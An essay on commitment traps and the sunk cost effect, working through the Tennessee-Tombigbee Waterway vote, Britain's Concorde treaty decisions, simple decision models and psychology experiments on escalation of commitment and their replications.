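# Commitment traps: how past investment in a capability makes later restraint harder to accept

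## What a commitment trap is

A commitment trap is a situation in which past investment in a capability makes it harder for decision-makers to accept restraint on it. A government that has spent ten years on a weapon or a canal, or a company that has built its business around one product, often finds stopping harder than not starting would have been. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tried to explain why, and they disagree about how often such persistence is a mistake.

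A US Senate vote on 4 November 1981 shows the pattern. Senators were deciding whether to cut off money for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a 232-mile barge route through Mississippi and Alabama that the Army Corps of Engineers had been working on since 1971. Its defenders appealed to the money already spent. Senator Denton called it "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars" to end a project with $1.1 billion in it, and Senator Sasser said that termination would waste "funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer (1985) open *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* with the two statements as examples of irrational reasoning, though they allow that the senators may have had other motives too. The motion to stop the project failed 46 to 48, according to *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway* (1981), a scorecard from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group on the losing side.

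### The terms

A capability is something an actor can do, together with the programme, people and facilities that let it do so. In the case of the Tenn-Tom Waterway, the capability was moving barges from the Tennessee River to the port of Mobile without going down the Mississippi, and it included the locks, the dams and the engineers. Restraint means not developing, not deploying, capping, pausing or dismantling a capability that one could have or keep. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois led the attempt to stop the canal. In *Tenn-Tom Waterway*, a debate televised on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report in the week of the vote, he proposed outright restraint, dropping the project as Ford had dropped the Edsel.

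Sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present decision can recover. Remaining cost is what the actor must still spend to finish or keep the capability. Exit cost is what the actor must pay to stop, including penalties, debts that stay due, dismissals and clean-up. *To Continue Or Halt The Tenn-Tom Waterway?* (1981), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress completed six months before the vote, gives figures for all three. The Corps expected to spend $1.78 billion of its own funds and had obligated about $981 million by March 1981, which left roughly $799 million. Stopping would have cost $143.5 million for settling contracts and claims, making the site safe and closing land deals. The government could have resold land for about $29.6 million, so that part of the spending was not sunk. Stopping would have saved about $685 million net.

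People who agree that only future costs matter can still disagree about which costs are in the future. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, defending the canal on television, said that stopping it would save only $343 million because the project was "81% committed", while the League claimed a saving of $1.6 billion. Johnston treated the unpaid balances of contracts that the Corps had already signed as money already lost. GAO counted those balances as money Congress could still save, less a charge for breaking the contracts. GAO was right, because a signed contract is not a sunk cost until somebody pays it.

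### The argument

The claim that investment traps the investor rests on four premises.

1. Investment creates stakes beyond the capability itself.
2. Those stakes raise the price of stopping for the people who decide.
3. The reasons for stopping often appear only after the actor has invested a great deal.
4. Nothing else reliably lowers that price in time.

So restraint becomes harder to accept as the case for it becomes clearer.

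By 1981, stakes of this kind had spread well beyond the canal. GAO found that the Port of Mobile was in the middle of a $140 million expansion, partly to handle the expected barges. The paper company Weyerhaeuser was building a mill near Columbus, Mississippi, with about 800 permanent jobs, and an official of the waterway authority told the auditors that the canal was one reason the company chose the site. Local interests like the mill could influence votes in Washington because two members of Congress from Mississippi held key budget posts. According to an account from San José State University, John Stennis chaired the Senate subcommittee that set the Corps's recommended budget, and Jamie Whitten chaired the House Committee on Appropriations. On this account, the project's total costs and benefits mattered less than who benefited and who paid.

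The logic is easier to check in symbols. A decider who weighs everything will stop when

R + H > B + X + K

where R is the remaining cost that stopping saves, H the harm that it avoids, B the benefit that it gives up, X the exit cost, and K whatever the decider personally or politically loses by stopping, such as votes, a post or a reputation for good judgement. Sunk cost has no term of its own. It works indirectly: as construction goes on, R shrinks, while K tends to grow and X often grows with it. New evidence may then raise H or lower B, and still come too late to tip the balance. Some deciders also add a term for the money already gone. That is the error in the two senators' speeches, taken at their word, and Arkes and Blumer went on to produce it in experiments.

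The conclusion is therefore only a tendency, and strong enough evidence of harm will outweigh any K. The fourth premise also matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because a payment to the losers, a new use for the plant or a rule agreed beforehand could each lower X or K. If such measures usually work, past investment makes restraint harder to accept but still possible.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

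The premise that reasons for restraint arrive late goes back to Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of late change to constituencies, the people and organisations who defend the technology because their income, career or standing depends on it. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could correct cheaply once they had learned more, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

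GAO's auditors described much the same predicament on the Tombigbee. They wrote that one could have raised a number of substantive concerns in 1976, when the canal was far less complete. In March 1981, with 53 per cent of the work done, they saw only two major issues left: whether the money saved by stopping justified abandoning the investment, and whether finishing the canal would create a demand for costly improvements downstream. Yet they now had evidence that nobody could have had in 1971. They had checked 17 of the largest freight flows on which the Corps based its case, worth $77.5 million a year in shipping savings, and found that nine of them, worth $59.6 million, had never materialised.

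Some of the delay came from late reporting rather than the difficulty of seeing ahead. In January 1975 the Corps told Congress that the canal would cost $815 million, although its headquarters had received an estimate of $1.159 billion a few weeks before. Congress did not formally receive a figure above $1 billion until January 1976. GAO would not say that the Corps had been wrong to report the lower number at first, but found that it had ample opportunity to correct it during 1975. Collingridge's dilemma concerns the limits of foresight, so it leaves out the fact that people with a stake in a programme often hold the information that would count against it.

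The dilemma is also limited, because people foresee some dangers early. The House Appropriations Committee judged the Tennessee-Tombigbee economically unsound in 1951, twenty years before the digging began, and environmentalists went to court in the year it started. Congress heard those objections and went ahead, so ignorance cannot explain why they failed. The spending then made it more expensive to change course. For dangers of this sort, the argument needs a weaker third premise, that the reasons for stopping were known at the start but rejected, and that it was harder to win with them later.

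### Neighbouring ideas

Race pressure is the reason to continue that comes from what rivals will do, regardless of past spending. A state that has never spent anything on a weapon can feel it fully. The canal is a cleaner example of a commitment trap than most because the Corps of Engineers had no rival trying to reach Mobile first. In weapons programmes, and among companies building AI, heavy spending and fierce competition usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other. Usefulness can also be mistaken for a trap, since an owner has reason to keep a capability that is worth having on its merits.

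Technological lock-in (economists also speak of path dependence) occurs when users, suppliers and equipment are so adapted to one technology that switching is harder than staying, even where something better exists. Lock-in can result from thousands of small choices with nobody in charge, whereas a commitment trap requires identifiable people who could order a stop and would lose something by doing so. Lock-in may well account for part of that loss.

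Sometimes people make quitting expensive on purpose. A man who leaves a deposit that he will forfeit if he quits his exercise course is using a commitment device. An investor can also use a commitment device to bind somebody else, such as a later government, for whom it is a trap. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to get new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. He reckoned that no one in their right mind would stop the industry with "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

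A commitment trap also differs from losing the ability to stop, because a trapped actor can still stop but is unwilling to. Congress could have ended the canal in any year by refusing to fund it, and in 1981 the Senate came within two votes of doing so. If an actor can no longer stop, because the knowledge has spread or nobody can switch the system off, reducing what it would lose by stopping does not help. Barnett's account of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI is about this inability to stop.

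Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, used the phrase "commitment trap" earlier for a deterrent threat that binds whoever makes it. If the United States threatens nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack, and the attack comes anyway, the president will feel compelled to carry out the threat to protect a reputation for keeping commitments. Sagan argues that this compulsion makes the threat credible but also makes nuclear use more likely. In both Sagan's trap and the one this report describes, a past act makes restraint harder. But Sagan's trap works through words and reputation, requires no spending, and takes effect only when an enemy acts.

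### Would the actor start now?

Asking whether an actor would start a programme today, knowing what it knows now but having spent nothing, helps to separate the effect of past investment from other reasons for continuing. This hypothetical removes only the spending and what it created, while the actor's rivals, its knowledge and the programme's usefulness stay the same. If the actor would still start, competition or merit is enough to explain why the programme continues. If the actor would not start but continues anyway, past investment is the reason.

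We can't observe what the same actor would have chosen had it spent nothing, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as a fresh estimate for the whole project or the choices of similar actors who never invested. The Corps made such an estimate for the Tennessee-Tombigbee canal in 1976. It put the benefits at 1.08 times the costs, down from 1.6 when construction began, and the Chief of Engineers called the new ratio "marginal, but yet certainly satisfactory". With benefits only 8 per cent above costs, a new proposal in 1981 would probably have been rejected because of the missing freight that GAO found.

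But the Corps also calculated the ratio for the unfinished part alone and got 3 to 1. That calculation excluded the first billion dollars, which had already been spent, but still included nearly all the benefits, because a finished canal would bring in an estimated $136.9 million a year, compared with about $12 million from the part already in use. Johnston made this argument on television, and it doesn't depend on the fear of waste. A sensible person could refuse to start the canal and still vote to finish it. So a "no" to the question shows that past investment affects the outcome, but it doesn't show whether carrying on is an error.

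The forecasts were wrong here too. The finished waterway, which had cost about $2 billion, was dedicated on 1 June 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New waterway*. The Corps had predicted 27 million tons of cargo in the first year, but traffic peaked at about 8 million and now runs at 6.5 to 7 million, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway*. As a crude estimate, if the shipping savings shrank in proportion to the tonnage, the Corps's ratio of 3 to 1 falls to about 1 to 1, so even on the best argument for finishing the canal, doing so would have only roughly broken even.

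## When past spending is a sound reason to continue

An owner can end up in a commitment trap without making a mistake, as the case for finishing the half-built canal showed. Economists advise people to ignore money they cannot get back, but an owner who follows that advice will often still continue.

### The decision rule

An owner should continue if

B − R > S − X

where B, R and X are the benefit, remaining cost and exit cost, as before, and S is whatever stopping yields, such as the resale value of land and machines. The left side is what the owner gets by finishing, and the right side what the owner gets by stopping. The gap between the two sides is the price of stopping, the least that somebody would have to offer the owner for a willing halt. The rule leaves out K, the decider's personal or political loss, and it counts harm only if the owner has to bear it.

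Suppose a project costs 10 and its owner starts it expecting a value of 15 and so a profit of 5. After spending 9, the owner learns that the finished project will be worth only 3 and will do an expected harm of 4 to other people. Nothing can be resold, and stopping is free. If the owner had spent nothing, they would refuse to start, since paying 10 for something worth 3 loses 7. But only 1 remains to be paid, so finishing gains 2 and stopping gains nothing. Overall, the owner loses 7 by finishing and 9 by stopping, so finishing is the better choice for the owner even though the project was a bad investment.

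This choice causes a total loss of 2 (3 − 1 − 4 = −2). The owner's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the harm because the harm falls on other people. If the law made the owner pay for the harm, the owner would stop.

The timing of the news matters as much as its content. With a finished value of 3, the owner gains by continuing only when the remaining cost is below 3, which is after the owner has spent 7. An owner who hears the news earlier will drop the project unprompted. Beyond 7, each further unit of spending raises the owner's loss from stopping by one unit, to 2 when the owner has spent 9 and to 3 at completion. Stopping is better for everyone together at every stage. Even the completed project would bring in 3 and do harm of 4, so its owner ought to leave it unused.

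If the owner must also pay a penalty of 1 for stopping, and finishing still gains them 2, they would need a payment of 3 rather than 2 to stop. If the penalty goes to a contractor, it only transfers money, and stopping would still leave everyone together 2 better off. If it pays for clean-up, it uses up labour and materials, and the joint gain from stopping falls to 1. In both cases, the people who would escape a harm of 4 could afford to pay the owner 3 to stop, if they could organise themselves to do it.

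### Information, reputation and waiting

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to let sunk costs influence a decision, for three kinds of reason: the information past spending provides, concern for reputation, and limits on money and time.

Past spending can yield information that makes the next step more promising, even as the venture as a whole looks much worse. Suppose a prospector has an even chance of finding ore under one of ten plots, all equally likely. The first hole has a 5 per cent chance of striking it. After nine dry holes, the chance that there is any ore has fallen from 50 to about 9 per cent, but all of that chance now lies with the tenth plot, so the next hole is nearly twice as promising as the first one was. Spending can also be a warning, since a project that has run far over budget has probably proved harder than its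 planners thought.

*Mnemonomics* (2011), an economics paper on where sunk cost biases come from, gives limited memory as another reason. People who have forgotten exactly why they approved a project can infer from the large sum they spent early on that they once expected a lot from it. That is sensible if they really have forgotten and have learned nothing since that contradicts their old judgement.

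A firm that has put its capital and ten years into one product has less money and time left to try another. It would therefore have fewer alternatives if it stopped, which can be a sound reason to continue.

Reputation matters when other people must decide whether to rely on the owner. A builder who finishes a job at a loss may win the next customer. Similarly, employees will hesitate to learn skills that are useful to only one firm if that firm may soon change course. *Incurring Sunk Costs to Alleviate a Hold-up Problem*, an accounting paper, models this case. In the model, a firm may choose to spend money it cannot recover early, even though it could wait and learn more, because the spending shows prospective staff where the firm is going and gives them a reason to train. The reputation at stake here is the firm's, and protecting it can conflict with a manager's wish to protect his or her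 own.

Those skills then have little value elsewhere, and the same is often true of machinery. The less use others have for what the owner has built, the more the owner loses by stopping. In the example, if the owner could sell the half-finished works for 3, stopping would yield more than the 2 from finishing, and there would be no trap.

Uncertainty is a further reason to continue, which economists study as real options. An irreversible decision has a hidden disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose a half-built plant needs another 5 to complete, and in a year its owner will learn whether it is worth 8 or nothing, with even odds. Finishing now loses 1 on average, because the plant's average value is 4, and demolition brings in nothing. But the owner could instead pay 0.5 to keep the site in repair for a year, then finish the plant for a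 gain of 3 if the news is good or walk away if it is bad. That is worth 1.5 on average, or 1 after upkeep, so waiting beats both alternatives. Someone with an empty field has no such option, because the whole plant would cost 10, which is more than it would be worth even if the news were good.

Real options give the owner a reason not to demolish the plant, but no reason to keep building it during the year. So the argument is stronger against dismantling a capability than against pausing. It can also support restraint, because waiting to switch the plant on has value if running it might do irreversible damage.

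None of this overturns the economists' advice to ignore sunk costs. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged that advice. He suggested, among other things, that people who hate waste can use the feeling to resist temptation, by paying in advance for something they would otherwise skip. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, replies that Nozick's criticisms fail. Steele is right about the reasons given here, because in each of them past spending matters only through its effect on something still to come.

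### How debt changes the choice

Debt can make continuing a sound choice for a company's owners but a bad one for the company as a whole. Suppose a company owes its lenders 6 and its assets would sell for 6 if it closed today. The lenders would get everything and the owners nothing. If the company continues, it has a one in four chance of ending up worth 12 and a three in four chance of ending up worth 2. On average it would be worth 4.5, so closing is better overall. But the owners would keep 6 after repaying the debt if the gamble succeeded, and limited liability means they wouldn't have to cover the shortfall if it failed. Continuing is therefore worth 1.5 on average to the owners, while the lenders' expected repayment falls from 6 to 3. If the company had no debt, the owners would choose to close it because they would receive the full 6 themselves.

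An owner who can repay the debt in full whatever happens should ignore it when deciding whether to continue, unless stopping would make it fall due early. Debt distorts the decision when the company is close to being unable to pay, which is also when the case for closing tends to be strongest.

Debt can also lead owners to refuse a worthwhile investment. Suppose the same company is now worth 2, still owes 6, and could raise its value to 5 for certain if the owners put in 1 of their own money. The owners would refuse because the lenders would collect all of the gain. Borrowing, including by AI companies, therefore prolongs a failing project mainly when the money for the next stage is already in hand or comes from somebody else. Knowing this, many lenders write conditions into the loan that let them demand repayment before the money is gone.

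### Concorde

Britain and France developed the supersonic airliner Concorde together. Historical evidence points to exit cost as the reason for the most important British decision on the project, in the winter of 1964–65. The usual story is that the two governments kept paying for an aircraft that hardly anyone would buy because they could not bear to waste what they had spent. That story is so familiar that the sunk cost fallacy is also called the "Concorde fallacy".

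The two governments signed their treaty on 29 November 1962. The official text, the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has seven short articles. The first divides the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally. None deals with withdrawal, termination or penalties. In *La coopération aéronautique franco-britannique*, a study of the affair, the French lawyer Touscoz (1965) found no such provision in the unpublished annexes either. Neither side had a right to leave, and the treaty set up no procedure for revising its terms or court to settle disputes.

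Britain deliberately signed the Concorde treaty without a break clause. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) records what ministers and officials recalled at a 1998 seminar. Christopher Benjamin, a former private secretary at the Ministry of Aviation, remembered asking Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, about the omission. Thorneycroft answered that nobody could begin something so large with the French on the assumption of stopping. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the British left the clause out because the French usually backed out. If so, Britain ended up bound by a commitment device it had intended for France.

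Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 and wanted to cancel. By then, according to Touscoz, the official cost estimate had roughly doubled. On 18 November the Minister of Aviation, Roy Jenkins, told the House of Commons that the agreement did not provide for indemnities if it ended (Hansard, 1964, the record of Parliament). That was accurate, but a state that breaks a treaty can owe damages even if the treaty has no penalty clause. At Owen's seminar, Jenkins recalled that the law officers, the government's senior legal advisers, had privately advised that Britain would lose if France sued at the International Court of Justice, and might have to pay something like £200 million.

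Denza had researched the precedents behind that figure. They required Britain to compensate France for the losses its withdrawal caused, so the sum rose with the cost of the aircraft. The money France had spent on Concorde thus became part of what Britain would have to pay to withdraw.

On a rough calculation, continuing would have cost Britain less than paying £200 million in damages, even if Concorde earned nothing. In 1962 the Cabinet had an estimate of £150–170 million for developing the aircraft. Doubling that for 1964 and halving it for the British share gives about £150–170 million again, some of which Britain had already paid. *A treaty too far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002), a history of the negotiations, reports the same argument being made at the time, that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In January 1965 the government announced that it would stand by the treaty.

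The project was also young. By Touscoz's figures, French budgets for 1962 to 1964 had authorised 421 million francs, less than a quarter of France's half of the new estimate. Jenkins's account of the reversal does not mention a wish to avoid wasting past spending. Lynch and Johnman, in *Technological Non-Co-operation*, describe a Labour government that foresaw that the aircraft would be a commercial disaster and seriously considered withdrawing several times in the 1960s.

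The legal risk doesn't fully explain why Britain continued, because France might not have sued. Jenkins later received what he called strong, high-level hints, which he could not fully verify, that the French would have backed down if Britain had held out a little longer. Handel Davies, who was close to the French officials, had no doubt that they at least intended to go to court. If Britain still had to spend £150 million and could expect no revenue, the threat of £200 million in damages justified continuing on its own only if ministers thought the chance of having to pay was above three in four.

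Jenkins also feared the indignity of losing such a case and the effect on relations with Europe, and he expected opponents to bring up the £200 million in every later argument about public spending. Touscoz gives most weight to pressure from the trade unions. Cancellation would have put some 4,000 British technicians out of work at once, and he estimated that about 60,000 jobs would eventually be lost. The unions were raising K, the political damage from stopping, and this may have mattered as much as the lawyers' advice.

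The government did make a serious error about future costs. The programme cost British taxpayers about £880 million, according to Owen. Inflation accounts for only part of the difference, and withdrawing for £200 million in 1965 would probably have been cheap. In 1967, Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation used the record of earlier projects to forecast much of the overrun. He predicted that the aircraft would weigh 400,000 pounds, and it weighed 405,000. Colleagues called his paper "dangerous nonsense", and the managing director told him to tear it up. A government that badly underestimates the remaining cost will continue for too long even if it ignores sunk costs.

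By 1974 the exit cost explains much less of the decision to continue. In 1968 the two countries had defined a fundamental change of circumstances that would allow them to end the project together. Early in 1974 a joint committee of officials found that such a change had occurred, because the market had virtually disappeared. British officials still thought that France would probably sue if Britain left alone, but the two governments could now have released each other. Instead, in July, Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed in about fifteen minutes to complete 16 aircraft. Ken Binning, who directed the project on the British side, recalled honour as the reason. The decision was still a partial restraint, because the manufacturers had proposed building 60.

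Honour had also been a reason for starting. In 1962 the Cabinet committee that studied the proposed aircraft felt that it could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Sir Peter Baldwin, who was in the Cabinet Secretariat, recalled at Owen's seminar that Harold Macmillan, then Prime Minister, settled the matter by saying "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone". The decision of 1974 could reflect the same concern for prestige and rivalry as in 1962, a reluctance to write off twelve years of spending, or both, and the evidence doesn't show which.

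### Telling sound reasons from excuses

People defending a decision to continue can usually find an exit cost, a reputation to protect or an option to keep open that would justify it. If any case of persistence counts as rational when described generously enough, calling it rational explains nothing. Scholars have explained the same behaviour as rational and as irrational. Desai and Chulkov, in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, review theories of why computing projects overrun and arrive at two models, one of rational escalation and one of irrational escalation.

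Documents from the time of the decision help because they show which reasons the decision-makers considered. Jenkins was speaking 34 years later and had his own role to defend. His story is credible mainly because Cabinet and Foreign Office papers from 1964 onward show ministers struggling with the treaty and the risk of a French lawsuit. It would deserve much less trust if damages had first been mentioned in a memoir.

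It also helps to check what the owner does when the supposed reason goes away. An owner who continues because of a penalty should stop once the penalty lapses, and one who is only keeping an option open should spend no more than upkeep requires. The case for continuing Concorde passes this test in 1965 but does poorly in 1974. *Perfidious Albion?*, a study of Britain's withdrawal from the Airbus project in 1969, offers a limited comparison. The Labour government that continued Concorde in 1965 left Airbus, another joint aircraft programme with France, so neither French displeasure nor attachment to the aircraft industry was enough to keep it in. But Airbus was a newer project with a different market, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the Concorde treaty.

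The most direct evidence would come from owners who face the same future but paid different amounts. If those who paid more hold on for longer, sound reasons about the future cannot explain the difference. Guenzel (2020) looked for this effect in corporate investment. Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*, a summary of the research, reports that companies systematically fail to ignore sunk costs and are reluctant to sell off losing ventures. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, largely disagrees, arguing that the convincing examples come mostly from organisations and probably have causes outside psychology, such as competition. Guenzel's result suggests that firms' persistence is not always sound, but managers may hold on because they hate waste or to protect their careers. To isolate the sunk cost effect as a bias, researchers have to keep managers'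 incentives the same and change only the amount already spent, which is easier in a laboratory than in a company.

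## The sunk cost effect in experiments

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what has already been spent on it, with future costs and benefits held equal. Psychologists have looked for it since the 1970s, mostly by describing an imaginary project to two groups of people, telling only one group that money has already gone into it, and comparing their choices. People who read about past spending are usually more willing to carry on. The size of the difference depends on how well the researchers kept everything else the same and on whether participants had real money at stake.

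### The radar-blank plane

In the best-known of these experiments, Arkes and Blumer asked college students to imagine running a company that was developing a $10 million plane that radar could not detect. When the work is 90 per cent complete, a rival starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar but much faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would still spend the last tenth of the research budget. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee had suggested using its last $1 million on such a plane, and only 10 of them agreed.

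Past spending also made students more optimistic. When new groups rated the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100, the average was 41 if the project was nearly complete and 34 if nothing had been spent. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether people continued because they were optimistic or became optimistic to justify continuing.

They noticed a flaw in the comparison. One group was finishing a $10 million plane, while the other was considering a $1 million plane, which might well be a worse product. So they repeated the second question with a $10 million budget and got the same answer, but the larger budget also changed the remaining cost.

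| What students read | Still to pay | Full cost of the plane | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 90 per cent complete | $1 million | $10 million | 41 of 48 |
| Nothing spent, small project | $1 million | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| Nothing spent, large project | $10 million | $10 million | 10 of 60 |

One control matches only the remaining cost, and the other matches only the product. Someone who ignored past spending could therefore finish the first plane and refuse the other two. At the students' own estimate of a 41 per cent chance of success, paying $1 million to finish a plane is worthwhile if success would bring in more than about $2.4 million. At the same odds, spending $10 million to build one from nothing is worthwhile only if success would bring in more than about $24 million. In a better control, the company would receive a nearly finished plane for free, and students would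 decide whether it should pay the last $1 million.

Later researchers separated the money spent from how close the project was to completion. Conlon and Garland (1993), Garland and Conlon (1998) and Boehne and Paese (2000) found that closeness to completion had a strong effect and sunk costs had none. Being close to the end can be a sound reason to continue, though people may also like finishing things. Either way, the plane study can't show how much of the gap between 41 of 48 and 10 of 60 came from the money already spent.

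### Ski trips and theatre tickets

Remaining cost can't explain a subject's choice if the subject has already paid in full. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that they then discovered both trips were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that sunk cost explains the choice of Michigan. They told 86 students that they had won a free trip to either Michigan, worth $100, or Wisconsin, worth $50, and that they would prefer Wisconsin. Of these students, 44 (51 per cent) chose Michigan, compared with 54 per cent of those who had supposedly paid. Arkes and Blumer treated this as a test of whether it matters whose money is at stake, and found no significant difference. But students who have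 paid nothing have no sunk cost, so many of them may have chosen Michigan because they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite being told they would prefer Wisconsin.

The result also differed when Arkes and Blumer used the same question to test whether economics courses reduce the effect. Only about a third of the 181 students chose Michigan. Those who had learned about sunk costs in class that term were no less likely to choose it than psychology students who had never taken economics.

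In a study using real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people buying season tickets at Ohio University's theatre to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, and later counted their ticket stubs. They excluded six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, full-price subscribers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 discount group. Over the last five, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18 respectively, with no significant difference.

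The experiment measured real behaviour over several months, but the statistical evidence is weak. Price had no significant effect over the whole season, and the first-half differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that a higher price could have made people expect better plays.

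### Why past spending might matter

The economist Richard Thaler explained the sunk cost effect in 1980 using Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.

To illustrate this, Arkes and Blumer adapt one of Thaler's examples into a football game in a snowstorm. Let v(g) be the pleasure of the game, c the cost of enduring the storm and p the ticket price, and let v(−x) be the value, always negative, that a person puts on losing x. Suppose that someone with a free ticket is exactly indifferent, so that

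v(g) + v(−c) = 0.

Someone who has paid for the ticket will go if

v(g) + v(−(c + p)) > v(−p).

The left side is the value of going, with the storm and the ticket price felt as one large loss, and the right side is the value of staying home and wasting the ticket. Because each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before, one combined loss hurts less than the same two losses felt separately, so the inequality holds for any positive p.

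For example, let v(−x) be −√x, with c = 16 and p = 9. The storm alone has a value of −4, so the game must be worth 4 for the free-ticket holder to be indifferent. For the person who paid 9, staying home has a value of −3 and going has a value of 4 − √25, or −1, so they go. The storm lowers their value by only 2, from −3 to −5, compared with 4 for the free-ticket holder.

This works only if the buyer still feels the ticket price as a loss when the storm begins. Someone who has got over the payment will treat the ticket as if it had been free. That could explain why the difference in the theatre study disappeared after six months.

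Arkes and Blumer add a second element from prospect theory, which is that people particularly dislike losses that are certain. Cancelling a project makes its loss certain, whereas continuing leaves some chance of avoiding it, so continuing becomes attractive even when success is unlikely.

Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, tested Thaler's prediction and the reasoning behind it on about 500 Americans per question. Asked about a game in bad weather, 32 per cent said they would go if they had paid $40 for the tickets, compared with 14 per cent if friends had given them the tickets. This supports Thaler. He also expected people who had paid $300 to join a tennis club to keep playing with a painful elbow, but only 24 per cent of those who imagined this situation said they would.

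The same participants also gave answers that don't fit the proposed mechanism. If each further loss hurts less, losing $9 should hurt less after losing $1,000 than on its own, but 79 per cent of Li and Feldman's sample said it would hurt more. They may have been describing how upset they would be overall rather than what the last $9 added. Their gambling choices are harder to explain this way. After an imaginary loss of $30, only 24 per cent chose a one-in-three chance of winning $30 over a certain $10, compared with 60 per cent in the result Thaler reported. So people may well be reluctant to waste a ticket without valuing losses the way his inequality requires.

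Arkes and Blumer thought the deeper cause was a wish not to seem wasteful. They asked 89 students to imagine having two identical ready meals, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to eat one and throw the other away. Of these students, 21 chose to eat the $5 meal, 2 chose the $3 meal, and the other 66 had no preference. The choice could not affect anything in the future, so the test isolates the effect of money already spent.

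The same feeling can also stop people from spending. In another of their stories, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. If the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. If the owner had instead spent the $200,000 on a different new press, only 43 of 81 would, although the competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement in both cases. Buying it would have made the earlier press look pointless. A dislike of waste can therefore make an organisation keep its existing equipment even when a better replacement is cheap.

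In 1996 Arkes published a more direct test, which Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated with 659 people in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*. Participants imagined that they had nearly completed a project to make tents when a rival produced a better and cheaper one. They could abandon the project and sell the cloth for $10,000, either as scrap or to a roofer who would use it as a tarpaulin. The two versions differed only in how much was wasted, since the sunk cost, remaining cost and sale price were the same. In the original study, 88 per cent continued when the cloth would be scrapped and 66 per cent when the roofer would use it. The replication found a difference in the same direction, but only about 40 per cent as large. Zhu and Feldman also repeated two other studies. The result of one, about cinema tickets, replicated with a smaller effect, but the result of the other, about tax software,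 did not replicate. Participants hadn't seen the supposedly wasteful version of the software story as more wasteful, so that failure is weak evidence against the theory.

### Personal responsibility

A third explanation is self-justification. People who chose a course of action want to believe they chose well, and spending more on it lets them put off admitting a mistake. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. Some made the first allocation themselves, while others read that somebody else had made it. They then learned whether the chosen part had done well or badly, and allocated a second sum. Students whose own choice had done badly gave it more than students whose own choice had done well, and more than students who had read that somebody else made the failing choice.

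Staw was studying escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. He did not vary the amount already spent, so his experiment does not isolate the sunk cost effect. Giving money to a struggling division is also not necessarily an error, since it may need the money more. But that need would be the same no matter who had made the first choice, so only the effect of responsibility supports self-justification.

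Arkes and Blumer's aircraft experiment offers some evidence that personal responsibility may strengthen the tendency to continue. Of the students who imagined being in charge, 85 per cent would finish the aircraft, compared with 64 per cent (37 of 58) when the story was about "Acme Airlines" rather than "you". But only 2 of 37 would start the aircraft if Acme had spent nothing, which suggests that past spending influences people even when they weren't responsible for it.

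Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had limited success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. The research network FORRT records that failure in its entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, along with a mixed result by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered study, in which the researchers publicly fixed their plan beforehand. Self-justification may still be real, but Staw's experiment is now weak evidence for it.

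The cause of the effect matters when a successor wants to end a programme. A successor should find it easier to stop if people continue in order to defend their own judgement, but not if they continue because they hate waste. Some evidence suggests that people do respond to money that others have spent. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports this "interpersonal" effect in hypothetical scenarios.

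### How large is the effect?

Reviews of the whole literature support the sunk cost effect more strongly than these individual replications do. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that people who have already spent more money and time escalate more.

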